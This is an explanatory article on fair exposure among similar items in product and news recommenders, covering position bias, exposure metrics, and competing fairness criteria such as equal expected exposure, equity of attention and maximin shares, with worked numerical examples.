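# Fair exposure among similar items in product and news recommenders

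## How a recommender chooses between similar items

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a large collection and ranks them for a particular person. Online shops use recommenders to suggest products, and news services use them to suggest articles. The collection often holds several items that would serve the person about equally well, such as a dozen similarly priced electric kettles or five reports of one election result. Only one can come first, and people look at the top of a list far more than at the rest, so the maker of the kettle in eighth place may lose most of its possible customers to a kettle that is no better.

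Researchers who work on fair exposure study how a platform should divide attention among similar items. An *item* is anything a system can recommend, such as a product listing or news article. A *provider* is whoever supplies items and gains when people see them, such as a seller, brand or publisher. *Relevance* is the system's estimate of how likely a user is to want an item, usually a number between 0 and 1. Here, two items are similar when their relevance to the same user or request is equal or nearly equal.

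### From catalogue to ordered list

Large platforms can't evaluate their whole catalogue each time someone opens a page, so engineers build a cascade, in which a method that needs little computation discards most items and more demanding methods evaluate the rest. *OneTrans-V2* (2026) describes industrial systems in which the first stage selects thousands of candidates from a catalogue on the order of a billion items, a light model cuts these to hundreds, and a heavier model produces the final order.

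Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger (2025), in *Clicks Versus Conversion*, describe one such pipeline at Digitec Galaxus, a Swiss online retailer with more than 25 million products. When a shopper opens the page for a bedside lamp, for example, the system fills a panel of "similar items". It first retrieves products that visitors tend to view in the same sessions as the lamp, then removes those that fail strict requirements, such as availability. A scoring model predicts how likely each remaining product is to succeed with shoppers, and the system sorts the products by that score. Finally, it makes minor changes to the order, for instance to meet marketing constraints. The panel holds up to 16 products, but a standard desktop screen shows only four and a half of them at first.

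Item-to-item recommendation, familiar from panels headed "customers who viewed this also viewed", starts from an item and finds related ones through the behaviour of past customers. Counting how many buyers of product A also bought product B works badly, because so many customers buy bestsellers that they appear related to every product. Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's recommendation algorithm* gives Harry Potter books and trash bags as examples. Amazon's method compares the chance that a buyer of A buys B with the chance that an average customer does. If 4% of lamp buyers buy trash bags, and so do 4% of all customers, the bags have no special connection with the lamp. Amazon's engineers later found that this measure made products look more closely related than they were, because people who have bought A buy a lot of everything, on average, and they corrected for it.

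An item's relevance score depends partly on what the engineers choose to predict. Weiss and colleagues trained three versions of their model to predict clicks, additions to the shopping cart and orders, respectively, and ran them against each other for twelve days in spring 2025. The order model raised the value of sales more than five times as much as the click model. The click model relied more on customer ratings, and the order model more on past sales. If two lamps are equally suitable but one has better ratings and the other a longer sales record, changing the prediction target could plausibly reverse their ranking.

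News services score articles in a similar way. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes POPROX, a research platform that emails subscribers a personalized selection of Associated Press articles. Its model turns each headline into a list of numbers, combines the lists for the headlines a subscriber has clicked into one, and scores a new article by how closely its list matches the combined one. Because the model uses only the headline, two articles with almost the same headline will get almost the same score, however much the reporting differs.

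Many platforms re-rank items after sorting them. *Information Discovery in e-Commerce* (2024), a survey of the field, treats this as an optional third stage for criteria such as diversity, novelty or fairness, and *E2E-GRec* (2025) adds monetisation to these criteria. A common way to add variety is to fill the list one place at a time, lowering each candidate's score according to its similarity to the items already chosen. Maximal marginal relevance, one of the re-rankers in the news research software *Informfully Recommenders* (2025), works this way.

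Business rules also affect the choice, and in news, editors often set them. Engineers interviewed for *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) mentioned a cut-off date for weather stories. One recalled a recommender that linked a report of arson attacks at a New York synagogue to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day, the kind of match that a rule on sensitive topics should prevent. Advertisements may also fill some places, and the marketplace in *The Power of Linear Programming in Sponsored Listings Ranking* (2024) ranks them partly by price and its own commission.

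An item can drop out at any of these stages. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) points out that no re-ranking can recover a relevant item that the first stage missed. A fairness rule that acts only on the final order therefore does nothing for an equally good item that an earlier stage dropped.

### Three meanings of "similar"

Items with *equal predicted relevance* may have nothing else in common. For example, a reader may be just as likely to open a football report as an article on interest rates. *Substitutes* do the same job for the user, like two kettles from rival brands. The Digitec Galaxus panel tries to find substitutes. *Near-duplicates* are almost identical, such as the same phone case from three sellers or the same story from three outlets.

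Often, only some of the three relations hold between two items. A cheap kettle and an expensive one are substitutes, but they will not be equally relevant to a shopper with little money. Two listings of an identical phone case can get different scores because one seller has a longer record. Most fairness research starts from equal relevance, so it matters how a platform scores items that are the same to the buyer.

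A platform may choose between near-duplicates before its main ranking begins. Shopify, which runs online shops for millions of merchants, uses a model that gives every product a short code based on its content. Kangaspunta, Hajji and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify*, report that 78.9% of the codes their model predicts for recommendations belong to more than one product. When a shopper searches, the system fills each code with the eligible product that has the highest general quality score. This score combines the product's ratings and popularity, the brand's prevalence and the shop's sales, and does not depend on the query or the shopper. A new shop with an equally good listing therefore starts at a disadvantage, although Shopify also collects candidates by keyword and other methods, which may still pick up the listing.

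For recommendations, Shopify divides the probability of each code among its products in proportion to their popularity, and up to ten products per code can compete for 200 candidate places. If a code has a probability of 0.10 and three listings with popularity scores of 60, 30 and 10, the listings receive 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. This method raised the share of later purchases that appeared among the top 50 candidates by 15.8% compared with a rule of one product per code, which had left out listings that people went on to buy.

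Other designs remove one of the similar items altogether. *RecoAtlas* (2026), a test environment for AI recommendation agents, includes a tool that works down an ordered list of products and deletes any product that shares a label with one it has already kept and has a similarity to it above 0.95. The tool keeps the product that was higher on the list, even if its score was only a thousandth of a point higher.

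### Why platforms sort by relevance

The theoretical justification for sorting by predicted relevance is the *Probability Ranking Principle*, which holds that a system serves its users best when it orders items by decreasing probability of relevance. In the argument for this principle, each position has a weight for how likely users are to look at it, and the weights fall from top to bottom. The value of a list to the user is the sum, over all items, of relevance times the weight of the item's position. DCG, a standard score of ranking quality, has this form.

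Now suppose that an item with relevance 0.6 stands above one with relevance 0.7. If they change places, the value of the list changes by

(0.7 − 0.6) × (weight of the higher position − weight of the lower position).

Both factors are positive, so the swap helps the user. Such a swap is possible in any list that is out of order, so the sorted list is best. Singh and Joachims (2018) note in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* that this holds for any weights that decrease with position.

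Ranking by relevance gives little guidance when two items are almost equally relevant. The user's gain from the correct order is the gap in relevance multiplied by the attention that passes from one item to the other. As the gap shrinks, so does the user's gain, but the amount of attention at stake for the providers stays the same. At a gap of zero, the order matters only to the providers. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) observe in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* that even with perfect information about relevance, a system would face this problem, since it would still have to break ties and turn small differences into separate positions. Real systems have only estimates of relevance, and a gap of 0.01 between two of them may be noise.

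### Position bias and exposure

*Position bias* is the tendency of users to examine items at the top of a list more than those lower down, regardless of relevance. Researchers usually also assume a cut-off, below which users examine nothing. *Equity vs. Equality* (2026), for example, adopts a model in which the chance that a user examines an item depends only on its position and is zero below the last displayed position.

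*Exposure* is the expected attention that an item receives. Singh and Joachims define it as follows:

Exposure(i) = Σⱼ P(i, j) × v(j)

P(i, j) is the probability that the system puts item i in position j, and v(j) is the share of users who examine position j. If the system always shows the items in the same order, an item's exposure is the value of v(j) for its position. If the system tosses a coin to decide which of two items comes first, each item's exposure is the average of v(j) over the two positions.

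Singh and Joachims illustrate the effect with six job applicants, three men and three women, but the arithmetic is the same for six kettles, three from each of two brands. The relevance scores run from 0.80 to 0.75, and one brand has the top three. The exposure weights are the DCG weights, 1/log₂(1 + position). The last column multiplies relevance by exposure, which gives the chance of a click if users click on every item they both examine and want.

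| Position | Brand | Relevance | Exposure | Expected clicks per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.80 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| 2 | A | 0.79 | 0.631 | 0.498 |
| 3 | A | 0.78 | 0.500 | 0.390 |
| 4 | B | 0.77 | 0.431 | 0.332 |
| 5 | B | 0.76 | 0.387 | 0.294 |
| 6 | B | 0.75 | 0.356 | 0.267 |

Brand A's kettles have an average relevance of 0.79 and an average exposure of 0.710, while Brand B's have 0.76 and 0.391. Brand B's kettles are only 0.03 less relevant but get 45% less exposure. (Singh and Joachims give 30% in their introduction, but the figure calculated from their own weights is 45%.) The user would barely notice a different order, since reversing the whole list would lower its DCG by only 1.6%.

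The size of the effect depends on the weights, and DCG's weights are a convention. Diaz and colleagues also use a model in which a fixed proportion of users goes on from each position to the next. Brand B gets 49% less exposure than brand A if 80% of users go on each time, and 87.5% less if only half do. On a small phone screen, where most people may see only the first item or two, the faster drop in exposure is probably more realistic.

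Clicks in a real shop also fall steeply with position. Nguyen (2026), in *Contextual Visual Distinctiveness in Online Product Search*, analysed 56,931 searches at a mid-size online retailer that each ended in a click on exactly one product. The product in first position received the click in 16.5% of searches, and the product in tenth position in 4.0%. Part of that drop must reflect how well the products match the search, since the retailer tries to put better matches higher.

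When shoppers chose between two nearly identical products on a page, they picked the higher one about two thirds of the time. They picked the one that fitted the query better only slightly more than half the time. The retailer set the positions using information missing from the public data, so this was not an experiment, and some of the higher product's advantage may come from factors Nguyen could not observe. The results are still consistent with shoppers taking the first product they see when they cannot tell two apart.

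### What providers and users have at stake

Providers want exposure for what it brings them, usually sales, readers or advertising income. Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022), in *Fair ranking*, a critical review of the field, warn against equating exposure with these benefits. Two providers with equal exposure can get very different returns, because the value of a view depends on when it happens and who sees the item. A view of a breaking news story is worth little to the publisher a week later, and a restaurant gains most when the platform recommends it at peak hours to people nearby.

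A product also picks up visitors when it appears in the "similar items" panel on a bestseller's page. Patro and colleagues note that such spillovers can create inequality even when the main ranking is fair. Early exposure can also compound, because clicks an item gets at the top of a ranking add to its later popularity. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) examines this feedback loop on an e-commerce platform.

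Fair exposure also depends on whether one counts items or providers. Suppose one seller has nine of ten equally relevant listings and another seller has the tenth. Giving every item equal exposure gives the first seller 90% of the total, while splitting exposure equally between the sellers gives the second seller's listing nine times as much as each of the others. Neither approach is obviously right, but counting items rewards a seller who uploads the same product several times, which Patro and colleagues list among the ways providers can exploit a fairness rule.

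Nguyen found that the same product was more likely to be clicked when nothing else on the page closely resembled it. The effect was small, and far smaller than that of position. A typical change in distinctiveness shifted the click rate by about 5% of the rate expected from random choice. The extra clicks were also less likely to lead to purchases. Total activity on the page hardly changed, so a seller's gains came mostly from other sellers.

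The order of similar items affects users less, at least as the system measures relevance. But a relevance score is an average over many people, and items with the same score can differ in ways that matter to some of them. Diaz and colleagues argue that if a platform always puts one group's preferred version first, it serves other groups worse. They add that a fixed order can make everyone's information more alike and distort users' idea of who produces relevant material. This may not matter much for kettles, but it matters more when one newspaper's account of an event always appears above equally relevant accounts from others.

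### Why diversity is a different aim

Platforms that re-rank for variety are mostly correcting a weakness of the Probability Ranking Principle for users, rather than addressing fairness among items. In *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, Robertson (1977) showed that the principle is valid only under certain assumptions, and identified its main problem as assessing each document independently of the rest. Chen and Karger showed in *Less is More* that sorting by relevance is not always best for a user who needs only a few relevant results.

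Suppose 60% of people who search for "lamp" want a desk lamp and 40% want a floor lamp, and the screen has room for two products. Two similar desk lamps each have relevance 0.6, and a floor lamp has 0.4. Sorting by relevance fills the screen with desk lamps, so 40% of users see nothing they want. Showing one lamp of each kind gives every user a relevant product, and this benefit to users is the only reason to choose the more diverse list.

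Diversification does not help the maker of the second desk lamp, whose product was as relevant as the first but lost its place because the two were similar. Singh and Joachims distinguish diversification, which changes how the user's benefit is measured, from fairness, which gives items their own claim to exposure that the platform must weigh against that benefit. A fair system might keep the diverse layout and alternate the two lamps in the single place. Users would do equally well, and each maker would get half the exposure. Diversity and fairness are compatible in this case, and Diaz and colleagues argue more generally that equal exposure for equally relevant items can also help users see a wider range of topics.

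When Higley and colleagues built POPROX, they found that published methods for bias, fairness and diversity were hard to combine in a running system, because the methods often change the same component, such as the re-ranker, or pursue conflicting goals.

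## Exposure matched to relevance: the main fairness criteria

Most criteria of fair exposure go back to a rule that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012 for classifiers, programs that assign people to categories such as "gets the loan" and "does not get the loan". The rule is that a classifier should treat similar individuals similarly. Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika (2021), in *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations*, give it as a formula:

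D(M(u), M(v)) ≤ d(u, v)

Here d(u, v) is the distance between two individuals for the task at hand, M(u) is the set of probabilities the classifier gives u for each outcome, and D is the distance between two such sets. Because the rule compares probabilities, a coin toss between two identical loan applicants satisfies it, even though only one gets the loan.

The main difficulty is choosing d, the distance between two items. Pitoura and colleagues suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation could supply it, and that it should be public and open to revision. Researchers who study rankings mostly use the difference in predicted relevance as d and treat exposure as the outcome. Two kettles with equal predicted relevance must then get equal exposure, which no fixed order can give them.

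Dwork's rule only limits how differently a system may treat two items. A shop that shuffled its whole catalogue for every visitor would comply, because every product would get the same exposure regardless of relevance. Meritocratic fairness forbids favouring a less qualified candidate over a more qualified one. But Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, point out that an ordinary ranking by relevance already satisfies this principle, even when a tiny difference in relevance leads to a large difference in exposure. A useful criterion for rankings therefore has to specify how much exposure a given level of relevance should bring.

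### Equal exposure for equal relevance

Diaz and colleagues propose *equal expected exposure*, the principle that, for a given request, items of the same relevance should get the same exposure on average. To measure how far a system departs from this, they compare it with an ideal system that knows every item's true relevance and picks at random among all the orders that put the relevant items first. An item's target exposure is its average exposure under that ideal system.

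If γ is the proportion of users who go on from each position to the next, called the patience, the positions have weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, and each of m equally relevant items has the target

(1 + γ + … + γᵐ⁻¹) / m = (1 − γᵐ) / (m(1 − γ))

With three equally relevant kettles and a patience of 0.5, a fixed order gives them exposures of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The target for each is 0.583. The differences are 0.417, −0.083 and −0.333, and the error, which is the sum of their squares, is 0.292. Shuffling the kettles for each visitor would reduce the error to zero.

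Writing εᵢ for the exposure of item i and εᵢ* for its target, Diaz and colleagues expand the squared error into three parts:

Σ(εᵢ − εᵢ*)² = Σεᵢ² − 2Σεᵢεᵢ* + Σεᵢ*²

The first part, *expected exposure disparity* (EE-D), grows as exposure concentrates on a few items. The second, *expected exposure relevance* (EE-R), grows as more exposure goes to items with high target exposure. The third is the same for every system. For the fixed order of kettles, the sum is 1.313 − 2.042 + 1.021 = 0.292. Shuffling the kettles lowers the disparity to 1.021 and leaves the relevance part at 2.042, so users still get equally relevant results.

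The two parts pull against each other once the list also contains irrelevant items. The table adds three of them to the three kettles.

| Rule for ordering the six items | Disparity (EE-D) | Relevance (EE-R) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, kettles first | 1.333 | 2.074 | 0.296 |
| Kettles shuffled, then the other three shuffled | 1.037 | 2.074 | 0 |
| All six shuffled together | 0.646 | 1.292 | 0.391 |

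Shuffling everything produces the lowest disparity and the largest error, because half of the attention goes to products nobody wants.

The squared error is a total, so it can hide how unfairness is distributed among items. Diaz and colleagues note that two systems can have similar errors when one spreads the shortfall in exposure evenly over items of the same relevance and the other concentrates it on a few.

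A bigger limitation is that the principle covers only items with the same relevance grade. When grades differ, the ideal system puts every item of a higher grade above every item of a lower one. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (Singh and Joachims, 2019) gives an example with ten job candidates, five with relevance 0.89 and five with 0.88. If those scores count as separate grades, a patience of 0.5 gives the first five an average target exposure of 0.388, 32 times the 0.012 given to the other five. If the system rounds relevance to one decimal place, all ten score 0.9 and have the same target. The width of a grade therefore determines whether items with slightly different relevance get equal target exposure.

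### Attention in proportion to relevance

Biega and colleagues avoid grades by making exposure proportional to relevance. They call this *equity of attention*, after a principle in economics and psychology that rewards should be in proportion to contributions. No single ranking is likely to achieve it, because the weights of the positions have nothing to do with the relevance of the items that happen to be competing. The criterion therefore applies to a series of rankings. If Aᵢ is all the attention that item i has received over the series and Rᵢ is the sum of its relevance scores, then for every pair of items

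Aᵢ / Rᵢ = Aⱼ / Rⱼ

If attention is proportional to relevance, a candidate with relevance 0.88 should get only 1.1% less attention than one with 0.89. Biega and colleagues measure departures from this rule by putting attention (Aᵢ) and relevance (Rᵢ) on the same scale and adding up the absolute differences between them across candidates.

Unfairness can take many rankings to even out. One of the researchers' datasets contains 1,728 Airbnb listings in Geneva, with guest ratings as relevance. The ratings are so similar that each listing deserves nearly the same attention. When the researchers assumed that people look only at the first result, the methods that were free to reorder the listings brought unfairness close to zero about once every 1,728 rankings, roughly the time each listing needs to have a turn at the top.

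Because equity of attention adds up over requests, it also does not specify which requests should give an item its exposure. Diaz and colleagues object that a system might make up an item's missing exposure on requests for which the item is unsuitable. Suppose a shop shows one product per search. A steel kettle and a glass kettle both have relevance 0.8 for the search "kettle", but for "camping kettle" the steel one has 0.8 and the glass one 0.2. After 100 searches of each kind, their total relevance is 160 and 100, so the steel kettle should have had about 123 of the 200 showings and the glass kettle 77.

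If the shop showed the glass kettle 77 times to people who searched for "kettle", about 160 shoppers in all would see something they wanted. Showing it 77 times to people who searched for "camping kettle" instead would reduce that total to about 114. Both schedules satisfy equity of attention exactly. Biega and colleagues' method would limit this drop because it sets a minimum quality for each ranking, but that minimum is not part of the fairness criterion.

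Under equal expected exposure, the shop must split the "kettle" searches evenly and always show the steel kettle for "camping kettle". The glass kettle would then get 50 showings, 27 fewer than equity of attention requires, so no schedule can satisfy both criteria. Judging each request separately protects users better, but pooling requests is more useful where relevance changes from one request to the next, as on a personalised news page. A system may build such a page only once, so there is no later ranking for the same request to offset the order it chose.

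### What the group criteria ask of two sellers

Sellers and publishers usually have many items, and they may care more about their overall exposure than about any single listing. Singh and Joachims (2018) define three criteria for comparing groups of items, such as products from two manufacturers or articles from two news sources. Each uses averages per item:

- **Demographic parity:** Exposure(A) = Exposure(B)
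- **Disparate treatment:** Exposure(A) / Relevance(A) = Exposure(B) / Relevance(B)
- **Disparate impact:** Clicks(A) / Relevance(A) = Clicks(B) / Relevance(B)

Clicks are again exposure times relevance. The last two criteria, disparate treatment and disparate impact, are named after the kinds of unfairness they are meant to rule out. Both names come from discrimination law, where they mean something different. Pitoura and colleagues explain that, in law, disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute such as race, while disparate impact means that a rule has unequal effects even though it is the same for everyone. Their example of disparate impact is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), about an employer that required a high school diploma for unskilled work and so excluded applicants of colour. In the ranking criteria, "treatment" means exposure and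 "impact" means clicks.

Suppose sellers A and B each have three listings in a list of six. A's listings all have relevance 0.8, and B's all have relevance 0.5. With the DCG weights, the criteria require the following average exposure per listing.

| Rule | Exposure, A | Exposure, B | Clicks, A | Clicks, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by relevance | 0.710 | 0.391 | 0.568 | 0.196 |
| Disparate treatment | 0.678 | 0.424 | 0.542 | 0.212 |
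| Demographic parity | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.441 | 0.275 |
| Disparate impact | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.441 | 0.275 |

The last two rows are the same because the disparate impact criterion becomes demographic parity when all of a seller's listings are equally relevant. Dividing a group's clicks by its relevance gives the average exposure of its items, weighted by relevance, and when relevance is equal this is the simple average. The two criteria differ only when relevance varies within a group. In this example, the impact criterion takes less account of relevance than the treatment criterion does, although Singh and Joachims describe it as going a step further. They note that for single items it may make sense only if the system ranks everything uniformly at random.

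Demographic parity ignores relevance. Even if B's listings had a relevance of 0.01, it would still require them to get the same exposure as A's. Other proposed criteria of this kind guarantee equal or minimum shares of exposure.

Singh and Joachims also applied the criteria to 25 news articles about people, 15 from one source and 10 from another, with readers' ratings as relevance. The order that was best for readers put the second source's first article in fifth place. That order already came close to satisfying the disparate treatment criterion, so enforcing the criterion changed little. Enforcing demographic parity moved the second source's first article up to first or second place. Whether the original list was unfair to the second source therefore depends on which criterion is used.

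Averages per item also favour providers with large catalogues, because they count items rather than providers. Diaz and colleagues restate demographic parity using each group's total exposure, which gives large and small sellers equal amounts. Biega and colleagues say their method could add up attention and relevance by brand, which would give bigger organisations more exposure, and they treat the fairness of this as a policy question. Researchers still disagree about the answer. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) describes proportional exposure as an established principle in the field and gives relevance and catalogue size as examples of the merit that exposure should follow.

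All three group criteria can leave a single item with almost no exposure. Suppose sellers A and B have two listings each, and all four are equally relevant. Half of the time, the shop shows the order A1, B1, A2, B2, and the other half B1, A1, B2, A2. The sellers have equal exposure, relevance and clicks, so the shop satisfies every group criterion. But with a patience of 0.5, A1 has an exposure of 0.75 and A2 only 0.19. On a phone that shows two products, A2 gets no exposure. Singh and Joachims found the same pattern in their job example, where exposure still fell as steeply within a group as it had between groups before the correction.

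If A2 belongs to the same firm as A1, the firm may not mind. It matters more when the groups are broad, such as small sellers and large sellers, because the listing that gets no exposure may be its owner's only one. Fairness to individual items does not have this problem. Biega and colleagues point out that if every item gets attention in proportion to its relevance, every group does too.

### Comparing groups of users as well

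A system can give a publisher its fair share of exposure overall but concentrate that exposure on one kind of reader. Wu, Mitra and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation*, extend equal expected exposure to detect this. They take each item's actual exposure to each user, E, and subtract the target, E*. They then average these differences over a group of users U and a group of items D before squaring them:

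Unfairness = average over all pairs (U, D) of [average of E − E* within the pair]²

The formula can treat users individually, in groups or all together, and items individually or in groups, which gives six criteria. These differ in which errors can cancel out, because averaging over a group before squaring lets too much exposure in one part of the group offset too little in another.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with job advertisements, but a small news service works equally well. It has two readers in the city and two in the country, and two articles from each of publishers X and Y. All four articles are equally relevant to everyone, and each reader sees one article at a time, so the target is 0.25 throughout. Now compare three systems, each of which alternates between just two articles for any one reader:

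| System | Single readers, single articles | Reader groups, publishers | All readers, publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees only X | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| City readers see only X, country readers only Y | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Everyone sees one article from X and one from Y, and the two readers in each place see different pairs | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |

All three systems get the same score on the individual criterion, which Diaz and colleagues proposed, even though the first shuts out a publisher, the second divides the audience by where people live, and the third does neither. A perfect score on this criterion guarantees a perfect score on the other five, so the other five are useful only because real systems fall short of perfection.

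Scores on these criteria also diverge in real systems. Wu and colleagues evaluated 15 film recommendation models at seven levels of randomness on data from 6,040 users, and the individual criterion typically had a low correlation with the others. When they compared how well five models traded disparity against relevance, SLIM did best on the individual criterion but worst on all four criteria that combine users.

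Measures that combine fairness with relevance in other ways have similar problems. *Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?* (Rampisela, 2024) tested the existing ones on four datasets and four recommenders. Most correlated only weakly with one another and sometimes gave contradictory results. They also tended to produce scores near the bottom of their range, which makes it hard to tell a fair system from an unfair one. A good score on one such measure is therefore weak evidence that a platform is fair.

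### When proportionality is impossible or unwelcome

Singh and Joachims (2019) describe a request for which one item has relevance 1 and the others have relevance close to 0. Proportionality would give the others almost no exposure, but one of them has to be ranked second, and that position still gets a good deal of attention. With the DCG weights, the second item gets 63% as much exposure as the first, even if it is only 1% as relevant.

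The problem also arises in less extreme cases. In the earlier list of six, seller A's listings get at most 1.82 times the exposure of B's, even when all of A's are ranked first. If A's listings have relevance 0.8 and B's 0.4, proportionality requires a ratio of 2, which no order can achieve.

To deal with this, Singh and Joachims replace the equation with an inequality. Let Mᵢ be the merit of item i. Whenever Mᵢ ≥ Mⱼ > 0, they require

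Exposure(i) / Mᵢ ≤ Exposure(j) / Mⱼ

The inequality prevents a more relevant item from getting more than its proportional share of exposure compared with a less relevant one, but allows it to get less. Less relevant items can therefore get more exposure than their relevance justifies, and even a completely random order satisfies the inequality. Singh and Joachims rely on the system's other goal, serving users well, to keep relevant items near the top.

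They also let the platform choose merit as a function of relevance, such as relevance itself, its square or its square root. For items with relevance 0.8 and 0.5, these give exposure ratios of 1.6, 2.56 and 1.26. The theory gives no reason to prefer one of them, so a platform that has adopted "proportional" exposure still has to decide how much more exposure the more relevant item should get.

Even where exact proportionality is possible, users may not want it. Suppose a screen shows one product, and the shop has one product with relevance 1 and 100 products with relevance 0.01. The weak products have a total relevance of 1, so together they get half of all showings. About half of the shoppers would see something they almost certainly don't want instead of the ideal product. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) presents exposure in proportion to relevance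 as a remedy for systems that show niche films to a general audience to even out exposure. But in a large catalogue, proportional exposure can also show many users items they don't want, unless the platform first removes the weak candidates. Proportionality makes most sense among items that are already similar, where it makes recommendations only slightly worse for users.

### Does relevance measure merit?

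All of these criteria except demographic parity assume that an item with higher predicted relevance deserves more exposure. Biega and colleagues state this assumption openly, treating relevance as a stand-in for worthiness on the grounds that the system's prediction is the best information currently available.

One objection is that an item, such as a kettle, can't deserve anything. In their survey *Fairness in Ranking*, Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022) hold that fairness applies mainly where the data describe people, although some of the same algorithms work for other things. Singh and Joachims partly concede this, saying that we may not want to give strong rights to library books when a reader is looking for one. The usual reply is that people make or sell the items and earn money from their exposure. That is a good reason to care about sellers and writers, but it supports fairness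 between providers better than fairness between listings.

Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023), in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, question whether relevance is a suitable measure of an item's "worthiness" of exposure. (Biega is also the first author of *Equity of Attention*.) They suspect that researchers chose it for convenience, because information retrieval developed the concept to produce useful lists for searchers, not to divide opportunities among the listed items. Worthiness could mean the value of showing an item, but that value differs for each party. An employer gains from seeing qualified candidates who will stay, while a candidate gains from being seen by employers who are likely to hire. Worthiness could also mean what the item deserves regardless of the consequences. Relevance scores based on clicks reflect only the searcher's side.

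They propose five tests for a relevance score that is meant to guide fair exposure:

- **Credibility:** worthier items get higher scores.
- **Consistency:** the scores settle down as the system gets more data.
- **Stability:** repeated runs give similar scores.
- **Comparability:** ratios between scores match ratios between true worth.
- **Availability:** every item has an unbiased score.

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained a ranking model on simulated clicks, using one dataset of Wikimedia articles and two artificial ones, and treated the known relevance labels as true worth. On all three datasets, the model's scores passed the first three tests and failed the last two. The failure on comparability matters most here, because scores that rank items well can still be a poor basis for dividing exposure. Ranking only requires the right order, chiefly near the top, while dividing exposure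 in proportion to relevance requires the right ratios. On the Wikimedia data, the model's top ten had a high NDCG of 0.90, but the correlation between predicted and true relevance over all items was only 0.27.

Group averages did better, and their ratios stayed close to the true ratios on all three datasets. This gives some practical support to group criteria, though the two groups in the artificial data were equal by design.

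Relevance ratios depend on the scale chosen for the scores, even when the scores contain no errors. For their news example, Singh and Joachims divided ratings from 1 to 5 by five, which makes a five-star article count as five times as relevant as a one-star article. If they had rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 instead, the same reader opinions would have given the one-star article a relevance of zero.

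Another objection is that relevance is only a forecast. Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, accept this and build a criterion on it. For them, a product's merit is the benefit that the user would actually get from it, and ratings, reviews and past behaviour are merely evidence about that benefit. Their basic rule is that if A is at least as good as B with probability ρ, the system should treat A at least as well as B with probability at least ρ. For a whole list, they require for every item x and every position k that

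P(the system puts x in the top k) ≥ φ × P(x is truly among the best k)

The number φ runs from 0, which leaves the platform free to do as it likes, to 1, which is full fairness.

They give the example of two products with average ratings of 3.9 and 3.8 stars from ten reviews each, and argue that always ranking the first one higher would be highly unfair. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one star and nothing else is known about the products, the 3.9-star product has about a 59% probability of being the better one, so their rule would rank it first about 59% of the time. With 1,000 reviews each, the probability rises to about 99%. By contrast, if the shop showed one product at a time and divided the showings in proportion to the ratings, the first product would get 51% of them in both cases.

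This criterion avoids some of the difficulties above. It uses only the order of merits, so doubling or squaring all of them has no effect, and the problem of comparability disappears. If a platform is sure that one product suits a request and 100 others do not, it can show that product every time. However, the platform needs accurate probabilities instead of accurate ratios, and these may be no easier to get.

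But the uncertainty rule does nothing about small differences that are real. A platform with enough data to be certain that one kettle is slightly better would put it first for everybody, and the maker of the other would lose as much as under plain sorting. Singh and colleagues accept this because they consider a ranking unfair only when an item with more merit fares worse than one with less. Sellers can therefore appeal to the uncertainty rule if the platform can't know that their product is worse, but they need proportionality if their complaint is that it is only slightly worse.

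Ignoring the size of differences in merit also has odd results for risky items. Suppose product A is certain to have merit 1, while product B has a 1% chance of merit 1,000 and a 99% chance of merit 0. B's expected merit is 10, but a fully fair system could put it first only 1% of the time. Singh and colleagues reply that a platform that wants to favor such risky items should include that preference in its definition of merit.

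They also make an argument about incentives. A shop might have one reliable product and 50 new ones, and know that one of the new ones is slightly better than the reliable product and the rest are useless, but not know which is the better one. If the shop cares only about sales, it can show the reliable product and lose almost nothing. A fully fair shop must show each new product 2% of the time, and it will disappoint nearly every customer until it finds the good one. The shop, rather than the new sellers, then bears the losses from not knowing which product is good, so it has a reason to find out more about them. The harm to customers in the meantime is one reason to set φ below 1.

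Someone still has to decide how to estimate merit from the evidence, and a platform could build a bias against new sellers into its probabilities. Singh and colleagues agree that their approach moves the moral choices into this estimate, and they think the choices belong there. An outsider can question a stated assumption, such as how much ten reviews reveal about a product, more easily than a choice hidden inside a ranking formula.

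## Equal shares, guaranteed minimums and measures of inequality

Except for demographic parity, the criteria in the last section need a measure of merit, and people can dispute any such measure. Another approach, borrowed from the economics of income, is to examine how a platform distributes exposure across all items. This approach can still account for relevance, either as a separate goal or by dividing each item's exposure by its merit.

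Suppose four sellers each offer a kettle of equal quality, and a shop has 20 units of exposure a day to divide among them. Plan P gives the sellers 10, 5, 3 and 2 units, and Plan Q gives them 7, 6, 6 and 1. Which plan is fairer depends on which of the criteria below is applied.

### Equal shares and guaranteed minimums

*Equality of exposure* requires the same exposure for every item, which here means 5 units per kettle. This favours items that few people want, because they get as much exposure as popular ones, and in a large catalogue it makes recommendations worse for users. Among equally relevant items, it does not make recommendations worse and is the same requirement as equal expected exposure.

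A platform can instead guarantee every item a minimum and distribute the rest as it likes. A platform that shows k items to each of m users has km places to fill. With n items, the *maximin share* is km/n rounded down, which is the largest whole number of places it can guarantee to every item. FairRec, a re-ranking algorithm, uses this guarantee. In the kettle example, the share is 5 units. Two sellers reach it under plan P and three under plan Q, so Q looks fairer.

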